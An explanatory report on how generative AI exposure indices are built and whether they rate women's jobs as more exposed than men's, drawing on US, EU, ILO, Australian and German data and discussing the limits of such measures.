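# Generative AI and the jobs of men and women, and what could follow for families and politics

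## Men's jobs, women's jobs and what "exposed to AI" means

Generative AI is software that writes text and computer code, produces images and speech, and can now carry out some office tasks from start to finish. It may affect men and women differently because they tend to hold different jobs, a pattern social scientists call occupational segregation. Any difference could also matter outside the workplace. A job is "exposed" to AI if AI could do or help with its tasks, but exposure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone will lose the job. In March 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, warned that generative AI would affect women's work more than men's. It found that occupations dominated by women were nearly twice as likely to be exposed as those dominated by men.

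Interest in how AI could affect families and politics comes from earlier job losses, especially American manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports. Economists have used those losses to study whether people marry less, have fewer children or vote differently when jobs around them disappear. Most of the workers affected were men, so the same effects may not follow when women lose jobs.

### Where men and women work

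The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that 86.6 million men and 76.9 million women were employed in 2025. (The figures average eleven months because a government shutdown stopped the October survey.) Office and administrative support employs 15.1% of working women and 5.6% of working men. Construction and extraction employs 9.4% of men and 0.5% of women, and installation, maintenance and repair employs 5.6% of men and 0.3% of women. Professional work, which includes teaching and nursing, employs 30.0% of women and 19.9% of men. The shares are equal in sales, at just under 9% each, and nearly equal in management, business and finance.

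The dissimilarity index, a common summary of such a spread, is half the sum of the gaps between the men's and women's percentages in each group. Across the bureau's ten broad groups it is about 27, meaning that about 27% of American women would have to move to a different group for their spread to match the men's. The index is higher with finer categories, because a group that looks balanced can contain very unbalanced jobs.

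In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, three of the largest occupations are registered nurses, elementary and middle school teachers, and truck drivers and driver/sales workers, with about 3.5 million workers each. Women make up 87.3% of the nurses, 79.2% of the teachers and 7.7% of the drivers.

Europe looks much the same. The Greek newspaper To Vima and Greek City Times (2024) both reported shares from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for the third quarter of 2023. The closest figures for health come from the *Action Plan on the implementation of the European Pillar of Social Rights* by EIGE, the EU's gender equality agency. The categories match only roughly. For instance, the EU's machine operators include drivers, and its craft workers include metalworkers as well as builders.

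| US occupation group, 2025 | Women, % | Nearest EU group | Women, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 47.1 | All workers aged 15–64 | 46.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 70.5 | Clerical support workers | 65.8 |
| Healthcare support (aides, assistants) | 83.4 | Personal care workers in health services | 86 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 75.3 | Healthcare workers | 76 |
| Education, training and library | 74.4 | Primary and early childhood teachers | 88.2 |
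| Professional work as a whole | 57.3 | Professionals | 54.3 |
| Production | 28.4 | Plant and machine operators | 17.9 |
| Transport and material moving | 21.5 | Plant and machine operators | 17.9 |
| Construction and extraction | 4.3 | Craft and related trades | 11.1 |

Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the same divide by industry, with more men in manufacturing, transport and construction and more women in health and education. It also reports that only a quarter of people in Europe work in gender-mixed occupations.

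Women hold most professional jobs because of their numbers in schools, hospitals and social services. In the United States, they hold only 27.5% of computer and mathematical jobs and 19.3% of those in architecture and engineering, and they are one in five software developers. The EU has a similar split. Women made up 52.5% of its science and technology workforce in 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Women account for 53% of workforce in science and technology* (2026), but were still under-represented among scientists and engineers. Generative AI writes code as easily as it writes letters, so the jobs exposed to it include some held mostly by men.

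Men and women tend to do different jobs, a pattern called occupational segregation, so a change in one kind of work can affect one sex more than the other. If American employers cut one office job in ten, and cut men's and women's office jobs at the same rate, about 1.6 million jobs would go. Women would lose 1.5% of all their jobs and men just under 0.6% of theirs. Cutting one construction job in ten in the same way would eliminate 0.9% of men's jobs and 0.05% of women's.

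### Exposure, substitution and complementarity

Administrative assistants are a useful example, partly because there are so many of them and partly because office technology has already changed their work several times. The American bureau counts about 1.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants, excluding legal, medical and executive ones, and 91.9% of them are women. In the EU, 89.3% of secretaries are women.

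Exposure to AI means only how far AI could do, or help with, the tasks of an occupation. Suppose an assistant in a university department works 40 hours a week, spending 30 on letters, minutes, calendars, travel bookings and expense forms, and the other ten on visitors, phone calls and whatever has gone wrong that day. AI could do or help with the first set of tasks, so three quarters of the job's hours are exposed. An exposure index is a published list of such scores, and its makers may use more elaborate methods than counting hours.

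Suppose the department buys the software, and it saves each assistant eight hours a week after the time spent checking its output. Work that took 400 hours now takes 320, which is eight people's work. The head of department may let two assistants go, or may not replace the next two who retire. Economists call this substitution, meaning that AI does work a person was paid to do, so the employer needs fewer people. If the department relies on retirements, nobody is dismissed, but it advertises two fewer jobs.

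The department may instead keep all ten assistants and use the spare 80 hours to help students or run events it never had time for. The software then makes the assistants more productive in tasks that still need them, which is called complementarity. It is also quite possible that nothing changes, because the university may forbid staff to put student records into the software, or checking its output may take as long as the typing did. The exposure score is the same in all these cases.

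What separates the outcomes is largely the amount of work there is to do. The number of assistants equals the total work divided by the work each one gets through:

workers needed = volume of work ÷ output per worker

In the example, work that took an assistant 40 hours now takes 32, so output per worker rises by a quarter. If the volume of work also rises by a quarter, the department still needs all ten assistants. It needs 8.8 if the volume rises by only a tenth, and 11.2 if it rises by 40%. So a technology can save time in a job and still leave more people doing it, if demand for what the job produces grows enough.

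American projections for secretaries fit this arithmetic rather well. The Daily Herald reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to keep declining, and that Emily Rolen, an economist at the bureau, attributed the trend in office jobs to "productivity-enhancing technologies, limiting demand for employment". Medical secretaries and administrative assistants are the exception. They handle much the same letters and calendars as other secretaries, but the bureau projects 4% growth for them by 2034 because healthcare is growing. These forecasts would change if the software improved faster than the bureau allowed for.

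AI can also make a job worse without eliminating it. DevelopmentAid's *ILO warns generative AI threatens women's jobs* summarises the ILO's view that generative AI will probably affect the quality of jobs more than their number, through altered tasks, heavier workloads and more surveillance. Our ten assistants might keep their jobs but spend the eight hours they saved on another department's forms.

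How generative AI affects a worker depends on employers' decisions as well as on the software. In *When AI Met Gender*, Hyojin Seo and Heejung Chung of King's College London argue that managers more readily treat work as wholly replaceable when they already think of it as "supporting", and that employers are more likely to cut part-time, fixed-term and low-paid jobs, where women are over-represented, than secure ones. They also cite an experiment in which UK evaluators read identical CVs prepared with AI's help and were twice as likely to question the woman's competence as the man's. If that holds in real offices, a woman may get less credit than a male colleague for the same work done with the same software. The report is theoretical and draws on other people's studies, so it gives reasons to expect unequal results but doesn't measure how large they are.

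### From a score to families and politics

Exposure to AI could affect politics through several steps. An occupation with a high exposure score may lose jobs. Women's earnings may then fall relative to men's if women hold most of those jobs, or rise if men do. A change in relative earnings may affect who marries, who stays married and how many children people have. These changes may in turn affect how people vote or whether they protest.

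Any of these steps may not happen. The department may keep its ten assistants. Those who leave may find other work at the same pay, or the husband may lose his job in the same downturn as his wife, which could leave the ratio between their earnings where it was. Among part-time workers in Europe, 29% of women and 6% of men gave unpaid care as their main reason for working part-time, according to EIGE, so a lost job often removes a smaller share of the household's income when it was the woman's. A fall in a man's earnings also need not have the opposite effect on marriage from a fall in a woman's.

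Job losses can also affect politics directly, without any change in families, and fear of job losses can affect politics before any jobs have gone. Seo and Chung report that in a 2026 survey by researchers at King's College London, 34% of university students believed AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. This is evidence of what students expect and doesn't help predict whether unrest will come.

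If each of the four steps (score to employment, employment to relative earnings, earnings to families, families to politics) had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time. The 70% is only illustrative, but the calculation is a reason to be careful with any argument that goes straight from an exposure score to the birth rate.

### How economists isolate the effect of a lost job

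Jobs and marriages can decline together without one causing the other. Employers' answers don't settle whether AI is causing job losses either. In August 2026 the Work Foundation, a British research body, surveyed more than a thousand UK employers, and 36% had cut entry-level jobs. Most of the larger companies cited AI and automation as the cause. Employers may know why they cut a job, but they may also prefer to blame new technology rather than weak sales.

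Economists therefore compare places within a country. Some towns depend heavily on an industry that is about to shrink and others barely depend on it, but they all have the same national government and watch the same television. American studies usually compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which people live and work.

In an invented example, furniture factories provide 20% of the jobs in the town of Ashby and 5% in the town of Barton. Over a decade, cheap imports destroy a quarter of the country's furniture jobs. Multiplying the industry's share of local jobs by its national decline gives a predicted loss of 5% of jobs in Ashby and 1.25% in Barton, a difference of 3.75 points. Over the same decade, the share of young adults who are married falls by 4 points in Ashby and 2.5 points in Barton, a difference of 1.5 points. Dividing 1.5 by 3.75 gives 0.4, so each extra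 percentage point of predicted job loss goes with an extra 0.4-point fall in the share who are married.

On these numbers, marriage would have fallen by 2 points even in a town with no furniture jobs. Someone who looked only at Ashby would have blamed the factories for the whole 4-point fall. Real studies use hundreds of places, predict each one's job losses by adding up the losses expected in all its industries, and fit a line through the results, but the logic is the same.

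The cause of the factory closures matters as much as the comparison. If Ashby's factories had closed because the town was already in trouble, with younger people leaving and employers following them, the same trouble could have reduced marriage too, and the 0.4 would measure the town's general decline. So economists look for a cause that began outside the town, such as growth in a foreign country's exports or a fall in a world price. They also check whether marriage was already falling faster in the hard-hit places before the shock, which would cast doubt on the comparison.

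Even a clean comparison has limits. It measures only the difference between towns, so an effect that is the same in every town, such as national anxiety about work, is counted in the 2 points that looked like background. If the young adults most likely to marry move from Ashby to Barton after the closures, the gap between the towns widens even though nobody has changed their marriage plans. A town's average also does not show whether the laid-off workers or their neighbours stayed single.

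To study men and women separately, economists split the predicted loss by sex, using the share of each industry's or occupation's jobs that men and women hold. A male-heavy shock is a loss of demand that falls mainly on men's jobs, and a female-heavy shock falls mainly on women's. Ashby's result would be evidence about men if men held most of the jobs in the furniture factories. Evidence on women has to come from places that lost other kinds of work, such as clerical work or sewing. Women are still 73.9% of American sewing machine operators.

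## How exposure indices are built

The university assistant's score of three quarters came from counting hours in one invented job, whereas published indices cover hundreds of occupations. Most of these indices start from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists the tasks of each occupation and the abilities it requires. Index makers choose one kind of entry, score each entry for exposure to AI, and average the scores for each occupation. They disagree about which entries to score and who should score them.

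### Scoring abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, explain a measure they first published in 2021. O\*NET describes every occupation as a mixture of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. They listed ten uses of AI, including translation, image recognition and strategy games, and paid people online to judge how closely each use relates to each ability. Steele and Cruz (2026), who compare seven exposure measures in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, report 2,000 respondents, or 200 for each use of AI.

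The calculation has two steps:

exposure of ability j = sum over the ten uses i of (αᵢ × xᵢⱼ)

score of occupation k = sum over abilities of (exposure of j × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ sum over abilities of (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Here x is the respondents' rating of how closely a use relates to an ability, α is the weight on that use, and L and I are O\*NET's figures for how prevalent and how important the ability is in the occupation. A job that needed only reading, with an exposure of 5, and finger dexterity, with an exposure of 1, would score 4 if reading carried three times the weight of dexterity, and 2 if the weights were reversed. The researchers then rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across occupations.

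The 2021 index gave each of the ten AI uses a weight (α) of 1. The 2023 version kept that weight for language modelling and set the other nine to 0, yet its scores correlated with the old ones at 0.979. This suggests that the score mostly reflects how much of a job consists of listening, reading and talking.

This method can give very different jobs similar scores. Legal secretaries (1.149) and general paediatricians (1.146) are adjacent on the 2023 list. Both jobs require understanding what others say, but that shared ability is a poor guide to what will happen to either job. Data entry keyers score only 0.172 and rank 343rd, although software is good at typing up records. This is probably because keying depends on quick fingers, and respondents saw little connection between AI and that ability. The method misses the possibility that AI makes the typing unnecessary.

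Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it does not specify whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Economists at the IMF have since tried to answer that question with a separate adjustment.

### Matching patents to tasks

Webb (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measures exposure by comparing job tasks with AI patents, without using raters. Michael Webb, then an economist at Stanford, reasoned that inventors describe what a technology does when they patent it. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he extracted 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents. A title about classifying images, for example, would yield "classify, image". He extracted similar pairs from O\*NET's task descriptions, grouped related nouns so that near matches counted, and scored each task by how common its pairs were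 among the patents. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by how often workers do each task and how important it is.

The main advantage of this method is that Webb could test it on past technologies. He applied it to patents for software and industrial robots and found that employment and wages had later fallen in the occupations it rated as highly exposed.

Patents are a poor measure of jobs' exposure to chatbots. Steele and Cruz point out that companies can patent robots and scientific instruments more easily than the many small products built on a language model. Wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians are among the most exposed occupations on Webb's patent-based AI measure. Such a measure would probably miss an assistant's use of a chatbot to draft a letter.

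### Labelling tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the scores that later researchers have used most. The team, from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, worked through O\*NET's 19,265 tasks and asked whether a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. Each task received one of three labels:

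- E0 if the answer was no.
- E1 if a chatbot alone would be enough.
- E2 if it would take further software built around the model. (Raters marked tasks that needed image tools as E3, and the team then merged these with E2.)

The main score, called beta, gives E2 tasks half credit, because employers would have to invest in the extra software:

β = share of tasks labelled E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks labelled E2

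Tasks labelled "core" in O\*NET count twice as much as supplementary ones. The team also published a narrow score, α, which counts only E1, and a wide one, ζ, which counts E2 in full. On GPT-4's ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 on α, 0.34 on β and 0.55 on ζ, so much of the index depends on software that had yet to be built.

Team members, and contractors who had reviewed AI output for OpenAI, labelled O\*NET's 2,087 broader work activities and some of the tasks, while an early version of GPT-4 labelled every task. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether E1 applied for 80.8% of tasks. Each gave the label to about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 on α, but 0.59 on β.

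The contractors also had little experience of the jobs, and mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, O\*NET lists "execute sales or other financial transactions" for both online merchants and casino cashiers.

The half credit for E2 matters more than any of this. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 scores with different weights and counted the American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no credit for E2, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. The three MIT researchers argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to call exposure.

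A weight of a half may be slightly too high. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models rate British jobs and compared the ratings with workers' own reports of using AI. The best-fitting weight was below a half for most of the models, but the estimates were imprecise. One model gave 2.04, while the other eight ranged from −0.08 to 0.73, with an average of 0.33. The margins of error included a half for six of the nine. The estimates also reflect use in 2023 and 2024, when many employers had not yet bought the software.

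### The ILO's survey of workers

The ILO's index uses workers' judgments, which addresses the complaint that raters don't know the jobs. *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) builds the index for the international classification of occupations, which has no list of tasks as rich as O\*NET's. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the ILO's researchers therefore used Polish data that divide occupations into 29,753 tasks, and asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a representative sample of 2,861 of them.

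Experts then reviewed the workers' answers. Aix-Marseille University describes several rounds of Delphi-style discussion, in which experts give their judgments, see the group's and revise their own. The researchers used the results to train an AI model, which predicted scores for the tasks in the international classification. *ILO Working Paper*, a summary on a European University Institute site, describes the AI tools as "impartial arbiters" between workers and experts.

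The survey helps the index reflect real jobs better than the 2023 American scores do. However, workers who know their own tasks may know little about AI, and an AI model still produced most of the scores. Using the index worldwide also means assuming that a secretary in Warsaw does much the same work as one in Manila.

Gmyrek and colleagues sort occupations by both the average and the spread of their task scores. Two jobs can have the same average of 0.5, one because every task scores 0.5 and the other because half its tasks score 0.9 and half score 0.1. The second job has a core of tasks with little exposure to AI. The index has four levels, called gradients, and Gradient 4 contains the occupations with high scores across nearly all their tasks. Occupations with minimal exposure and those with none fall below Gradient 1.

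The spread improves on a bare average, but it still treats tasks as separate when some depend on others, a problem that Murugan and colleagues raise about exposure scores in general. If an assistant can't send out the minutes until the head of department has approved them, drafting them in five minutes may not save any time.

### Counting what people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts anonymised conversations with the company's Claude models by O\*NET task and by how much of the work the user hands over. Asking Claude to complete a piece of work with little further input counts as automation, and using it to learn, check or revise counts as augmentation. Steele and Cruz report that in August 2025 automation made up about 40% of use in Claude's consumer versions and 70% of use through the interface that lets businesses build Claude into their own software.

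In 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory turned these records into a measure of "observed exposure" for Anthropic. As Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula, a task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in the data and has a β of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings. A task that passes both tests scores:

observed exposure = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of the use that is automation

A task that people only do together with Claude scores 0.5, and one they always delegate to it scores 1. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time each task takes. Steele and Cruz put the average occupation at 0.08 and the highest at 0.73.

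Data on real use are a useful check on guesses about what AI can do, but a score of zero is hard to interpret. People may not use AI for the task, or they may use ChatGPT or a specialist legal product instead of Claude. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched scored above zero. Because the measure also includes a test based on β, a task that GPT-4 labelled E0 in 2023 scores zero however often people now give it to Claude.

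### One secretary, several scores

GPT-4's ratings give legal secretaries a ζ score of 100%, a maximum they share with 85 other occupations. On Felten and colleagues' 2023 list, they rank 144th. Both results put them among the more exposed occupations, but for different reasons. ζ is based on tasks, and software could speed up a legal secretary's work of preparing documents, filing and scheduling. Felten and colleagues' list is based on abilities, and legal secretaries read and listen a lot, though history lecturers and judges do so even more.

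The university assistant example shows how far scores can differ even between methods that start from tasks. The labels below are illustrative, and the scores weight tasks by hours, unlike those of Eloundou and colleagues.

| Task | Hours a week | Label with a 2023 chatbot | Label with a 2026 AI agent | Observed use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and minutes | 15 | E1 | E1 | Common, 60% automation |
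| Calendars and travel bookings | 10 | E2 | E1 | Too rare to count |
| Expense forms | 5 | E2 | E2 | Too rare to count |
| Visitors, phone calls, surprises | 10 | E0 | E0 | None |
| Score | 40 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The first two scores use the β formula. The 2023 score is 15 hours plus half of another 15, divided by 40. The second score gives full credit instead of half to ten of the second 15 hours, because an agent can open the assistant's calendar and booking sites. The last score multiplies the 15 hours of letters and minutes by 0.8, the observed exposure of a task with 60% automation, and divides by 40.

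### How well the indices agree

The indices built for generative AI rank occupations in broadly similar ways, unlike the older ones. Steele and Cruz found that Felten's and Eloundou's measures were among the most alike, although Felten's uses online respondents' ratings of 52 abilities and Eloundou's uses GPT-4's ratings of about 19,000 tasks. Webb's scores had little in common with the rest. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) could compare only 332 occupations across the indices, because Webb used the 1990 occupation codes.

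Henseke and colleagues' British index shows the same divide. Its rank correlation is 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures of generative AI, −0.47 with Webb's score for robots, and −0.58 with the probabilities of automation that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published in 2017. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rank jobs in the same order, and −1 that they rank them in reverse. Physical work, which robots threatened most, is least exposed to language models.

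Some of the agreement between indices arises because they share data or because one is used to build another. Steele and Cruz's measure correlates at 0.89 with Anthropic's, but both use records of Claude conversations. Mouchel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 across occupations between β and Anthropic's observed exposure, but observed exposure uses β as a filter. Among tasks that pass the filter, β barely predicted which ones people use Claude for. It ranked a used task above an unused one 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

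### Changing the AI that does the rating

Rating thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so most recent indices use AI models as raters. Henseke and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters. They had nine models from three companies rate 44 common work activities in each of 25 occupation groups, or 1,100 combinations. Each model followed the same instructions and estimated the probability of each exposure label, with a time saving of 25% enough to count as exposure. The researchers then combined the ratings with British workers' reports of how important each activity was in their jobs.

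The models ranked jobs in a similar order, with rank correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92 and a median of 0.81. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5, the cut-off for high exposure, was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another. The average score varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. The shares differed so much because many jobs score close to 0.5, so a small shift in scores moves them across the cut-off. Requiring a time saving of 50% instead of 25% also cut the share above 0.5 from 29% to 4%, while barely changing the order of jobs.

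The percentage of women's or men's jobs rated "highly exposed" depends heavily on the rater, though the ranking of office jobs as more exposed than building jobs does not.

The researchers also varied one thing at a time and measured how consistently the ratings ordered the 1,100 combinations, with 1 meaning perfect consistency:

| What changed | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the random seed | 0.89 to 0.96 |
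| The wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| The model's version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| The company | 0.76 |
| The model's version, within Google | 0.75 |

A new model version from the same company can thus change the ratings as much as a switch to a competitor. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared eight models and found that going back to an earlier version did more to change which roles looked most exposed than changing provider did.

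Such differences can affect conclusions about jobs. When Henseke and colleagues studied online job adverts and controlled for remote work, they found a clear positive link between exposure and new adverts after 2022 with seven of the nine models, and a small negative link with the other two. In their study of pay, all nine gave nearly the same result.

Averaging the nine models is a sensible precaution because it raises consistency from 0.75 to 0.96, but it can't remove an error that all the models share. They were probably all trained on the same articles about which jobs AI threatens, and may be repeating them. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports a high correlation with Eloundou's scores despite using completely different prompts, and treats this as validation, but a shared bias would produce the same correlation.

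### Old scores in new studies

Webb's scores and Felten's original ones predate ChatGPT. Eloundou's labels date from early 2023, and the labeling instructions described GPT-3.5-generation models, which could not operate a calendar or a booking site. The ILO's 2025 index replaced its 2023 version, and Anthropic's measure uses conversations from 2025.

Mouchel and colleagues made the most direct update of Eloundou's scores. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, rate O\*NET's tasks again. They told the models to imagine an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts, and gave them recent news and research on each task. Six of the seven models gave the E1 label more often than GPT-4 had. They labeled between 12% and 24% of tasks E2 or E3, compared with 41% in 2023, because they less often counted software that doesn't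 yet exist.

Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In the version adjusted to match Claude use, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Office and administrative support also fell well below its 2023 score, which is surprising given what AI agents can now do. The adjustment may explain part of this fall. Most tasks show no Claude use, so matching the data gives more weight to cautious raters, and the most cautious of the seven received about half the weight. With the adjustment, 30.1 million Americans work in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 39.0 million without it.

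Researchers still use the older scores. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, divided American workers by Felten's 2021 index to study how wages changed after ChatGPT. An index from 2021 suits this purpose because nothing that happened to those workers after 2022 could have influenced it. Later events could have influenced ratings by recent AI models. The nine models Henseke and colleagues used came out between 2024 and 2026, and the later ones were trained on text that already described who was using AI at work.

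## Whether the indices rate men's or women's work as more exposed

An exposure index scores occupations, so men and women in the same occupation get the same score. Any difference between the sexes comes from how many women and men work in each occupation. Most studies of generative AI find that women's jobs score higher on average, though some find almost no difference. Indices that cover patents or robots give men's jobs higher scores. The result depends on which technology the scores describe, on whether researchers average the scores or count only the high ones, and on the country.

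### Averaging the scores

The usual measure is an average weighted by employment:

women's average exposure = sum over occupations of (share of working women in the occupation × the occupation's score)

Men's average uses the share of working men instead. The gap between the two is the difference in average exposure. Here is an invented economy with three kinds of job and two indices that score them differently:

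| Kind of job | Women, % | Men, % | Score on index A | Score on index B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 20 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Professional | 50 | 44 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manual or service | 30 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Women's average | | | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Men's average | | | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Women's average on index A is 0.44 (0.20 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.1), and men's, calculated the same way, is 0.32. On index B, where manual and service work scores higher than clerical work, the averages are 0.43 for women and 0.44 for men. Both calculations use the same distribution of men and women across this economy's jobs, so only the scores differ.

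Clerical work accounts for most of the gap between women's and men's exposure on index A. The share of workers in clerical jobs is 14 percentage points higher among women than among men, and clerical work scores 0.8, so it adds 0.112 to the gap (0.14 × 0.8). Professional jobs add 0.03 and manual and service jobs subtract 0.02, for a total of 0.122. If clerical work scored 0.5, the gap would fall to 0.08.

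Many reports count the people in highly exposed jobs instead of averaging exposure scores. With a cut-off of 0.7, index A puts 20% of women and 6% of men in highly exposed jobs, so women are more than three times as likely to hold one. Women's average score, from the same data, is only 38% higher than men's.

A cut-off can also reverse the gap. Suppose that 44% of men and 50% of women do professional work, and that software developers, whose work scores 0.9, make up 5% of all men and 1% of all women. A cut-off of 0.85 would then count 5% of men and 1% of women as exposed, although women's average score would still be higher, at 0.44 to men's 0.34.

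The same formula can be applied to sectors instead of occupations. *Inteligencia artificial y empleo en España* (2025), a study of Spanish provinces, multiplies the number of women and of men in each sector by a single AI factor for that sector. The result reflects how men and women are spread across sectors, but not which jobs they do within them. For example, a receptionist at a building firm is given the factor for construction rather than one for receptionists.

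### Clerical work at the top of the scale

According to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), Gradient 4, the highest-exposure category of the ILO's 2025 index, includes 4.7% of women's jobs worldwide and 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries it includes 9.6% of women's jobs, and ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI* gives the men's figure as 3.5%. Women's share is higher mainly because they hold so many clerical and administrative jobs. The gaps are widest in Europe and Central Asia, where many women do clerical work and digital tools are already common.

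ITPro's headline wrongly equates exposure with job loss. Women in rich countries are 2.7 times as likely as men to work in the most exposed occupations, but about nine in ten women's jobs there are in less exposed ones.

Averaging the ILO's scores gives a much smaller gap between women and men than counting jobs in the top category. Murugan and colleagues applied the scores to employment figures for 40 broad groups of occupations in each country. Women's average was higher than men's in 126 of 138 countries (91%), and the median gap was 13.7% of a country's overall exposure. Women's exposure is therefore about double men's on the ILO's count, but typically about a seventh higher on the average. Mouchel and colleagues advise anyone publishing an exposure index for use in policy to report results under alternative choices. They meant other choices, such as how much credit to give software that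 doesn't exist yet, but the advice applies equally to the gap between men and women.

The ILO's March 2026 brief found women more exposed than men in 88% of the countries it analysed. It also reported that more than 40% of women's employment is exposed in several economies, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Philippines. Murugan and colleagues also used the ILO's scores, so the agreement between the two analyses on roughly nine countries in ten is weaker confirmation than if they had used independent scores.

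The brief's most quoted figures are shares of occupations, not of workers, so an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. About 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. In the highest exposure categories, the shares are 16% and 3%. People Matters, a human resources trade publication, reports that the ILO counted 82 female-dominated occupations, 89 male-dominated ones and 266 mixed ones. The percentages therefore amount to about 24 exposed female-dominated occupations and 14 male-dominated ones, with about 13 and 3 in the highest categories.

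Mixed occupations, at 28%, are nearly as exposed as female-dominated ones, according to the news site 7news. On this evidence, jobs held mostly by men stand out for their low exposure. The male-dominated occupations with high exposure are mainly in computing, such as software and web developers.

Women's jobs also rank highest in Australia, on a different set of scores. A government agency, Jobs and Skills Australia, gave every occupation an automation score based on how far AI could do its tasks. According to The Conversation's *Three charts that show how female-dominated jobs are actually the most exposed* (2026), women dominate 15 of the 20 occupations with the highest scores. Four are balanced, and men have a moderate majority in the other, financial dealing. Men dominate 17 of the 20 occupations with the lowest scores. Clerical and administrative work, which is more than 70% female,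 provides almost one in five of Australian women's jobs.

Lists of this kind depend partly on how finely statisticians divide work into occupations. Bookkeepers, accounting clerks and payroll clerks do fairly similar work, so they could fill either one place in a top 20 or three. The lists also leave out the middle of the scale, where most people work.

Anthropic's scores, which are based on conversations with Claude and count only tasks people already use it for, also rate women's work as more exposed. Anthropic compared the quarter of American workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30% who had none. It used survey data from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so AI could not yet have changed who held these jobs. The most exposed workers were 16 percentage points more likely to be women. They also earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% had graduate degrees,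 compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group.

That comparison is a poor guide to the average worker because it leaves out the roughly 45% who fall between the two groups. The unexposed group includes cooks, motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers. The most exposed occupation is computer programmer, followed by customer service representative. Most programmers are men, but women can still be the majority of highly exposed workers.

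### Studies that find little or no gap

*Algorithm and Eve*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that female and male workers face "roughly the same occupational exposure to AI overall". The brief averages results for 22 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and most of the larger EU economies, using 2022 employment data. The average conceals large differences between jobs. Women hold under 35% of jobs among IT professionals, chief executives, and science and engineering professionals, the most exposed groups. They hold more than half the jobs among business professionals, who are also near the top. Clerks, most of whom are women without degrees, are highly exposed but rank a little lower.

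The OECD's measure, like that of Felten and colleagues, scores abilities rather than tasks. This raises the scores of chief executives and engineers, whose jobs require a lot of reasoning and comprehension, relative to clerks. A measure based on tasks tends to do the opposite, because chatbots can complete much of a clerk's work but can't do many parts of a chief executive's job. The choice of measure affects women's average score because women hold most clerical jobs.

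In *AI transformation potential impacts both men and women in the labor market*, a study from the German economic research institute DIW Berlin, Sondergeld, Wrohlich and Redelings (2026) also found no clear relationship across Germany's 30 largest occupational groups. They used much newer scores from the job site Indeed, which extracted about 2,900 skills from American job adverts. Two AI models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated how far generative AI could use each skill. An occupation's score is the share of its advertised skills that AI could perform alone or mostly perform under human supervision.

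On this measure, exposure follows an inverted U as an occupation's share of women rises. Construction, which is over 95% male, and childcare, which is over 90% female, score low. Jobs with a more even mix, such as accounting, marketing and banking, score high. Software development has the highest score, 83.7%, though only 15% of German developers are women.

The researchers also report the shares of women and men who work at each level of exposure, and the gap is small. The middle row below was calculated by subtracting the other rows from 100%.

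| Share of skills AI could do alone or mostly do | Women, % | Men, % |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (childcare, for example) | 13 | 13 |
| 30–40% | 19 | 29 |
| 40–60% | 37 | 37 |
| 60–70% | 23 | 12 |
| 70–80% (accounting and marketing) | 7 | 7 |
| Over 80% (software development) | 0.6 | 2 |

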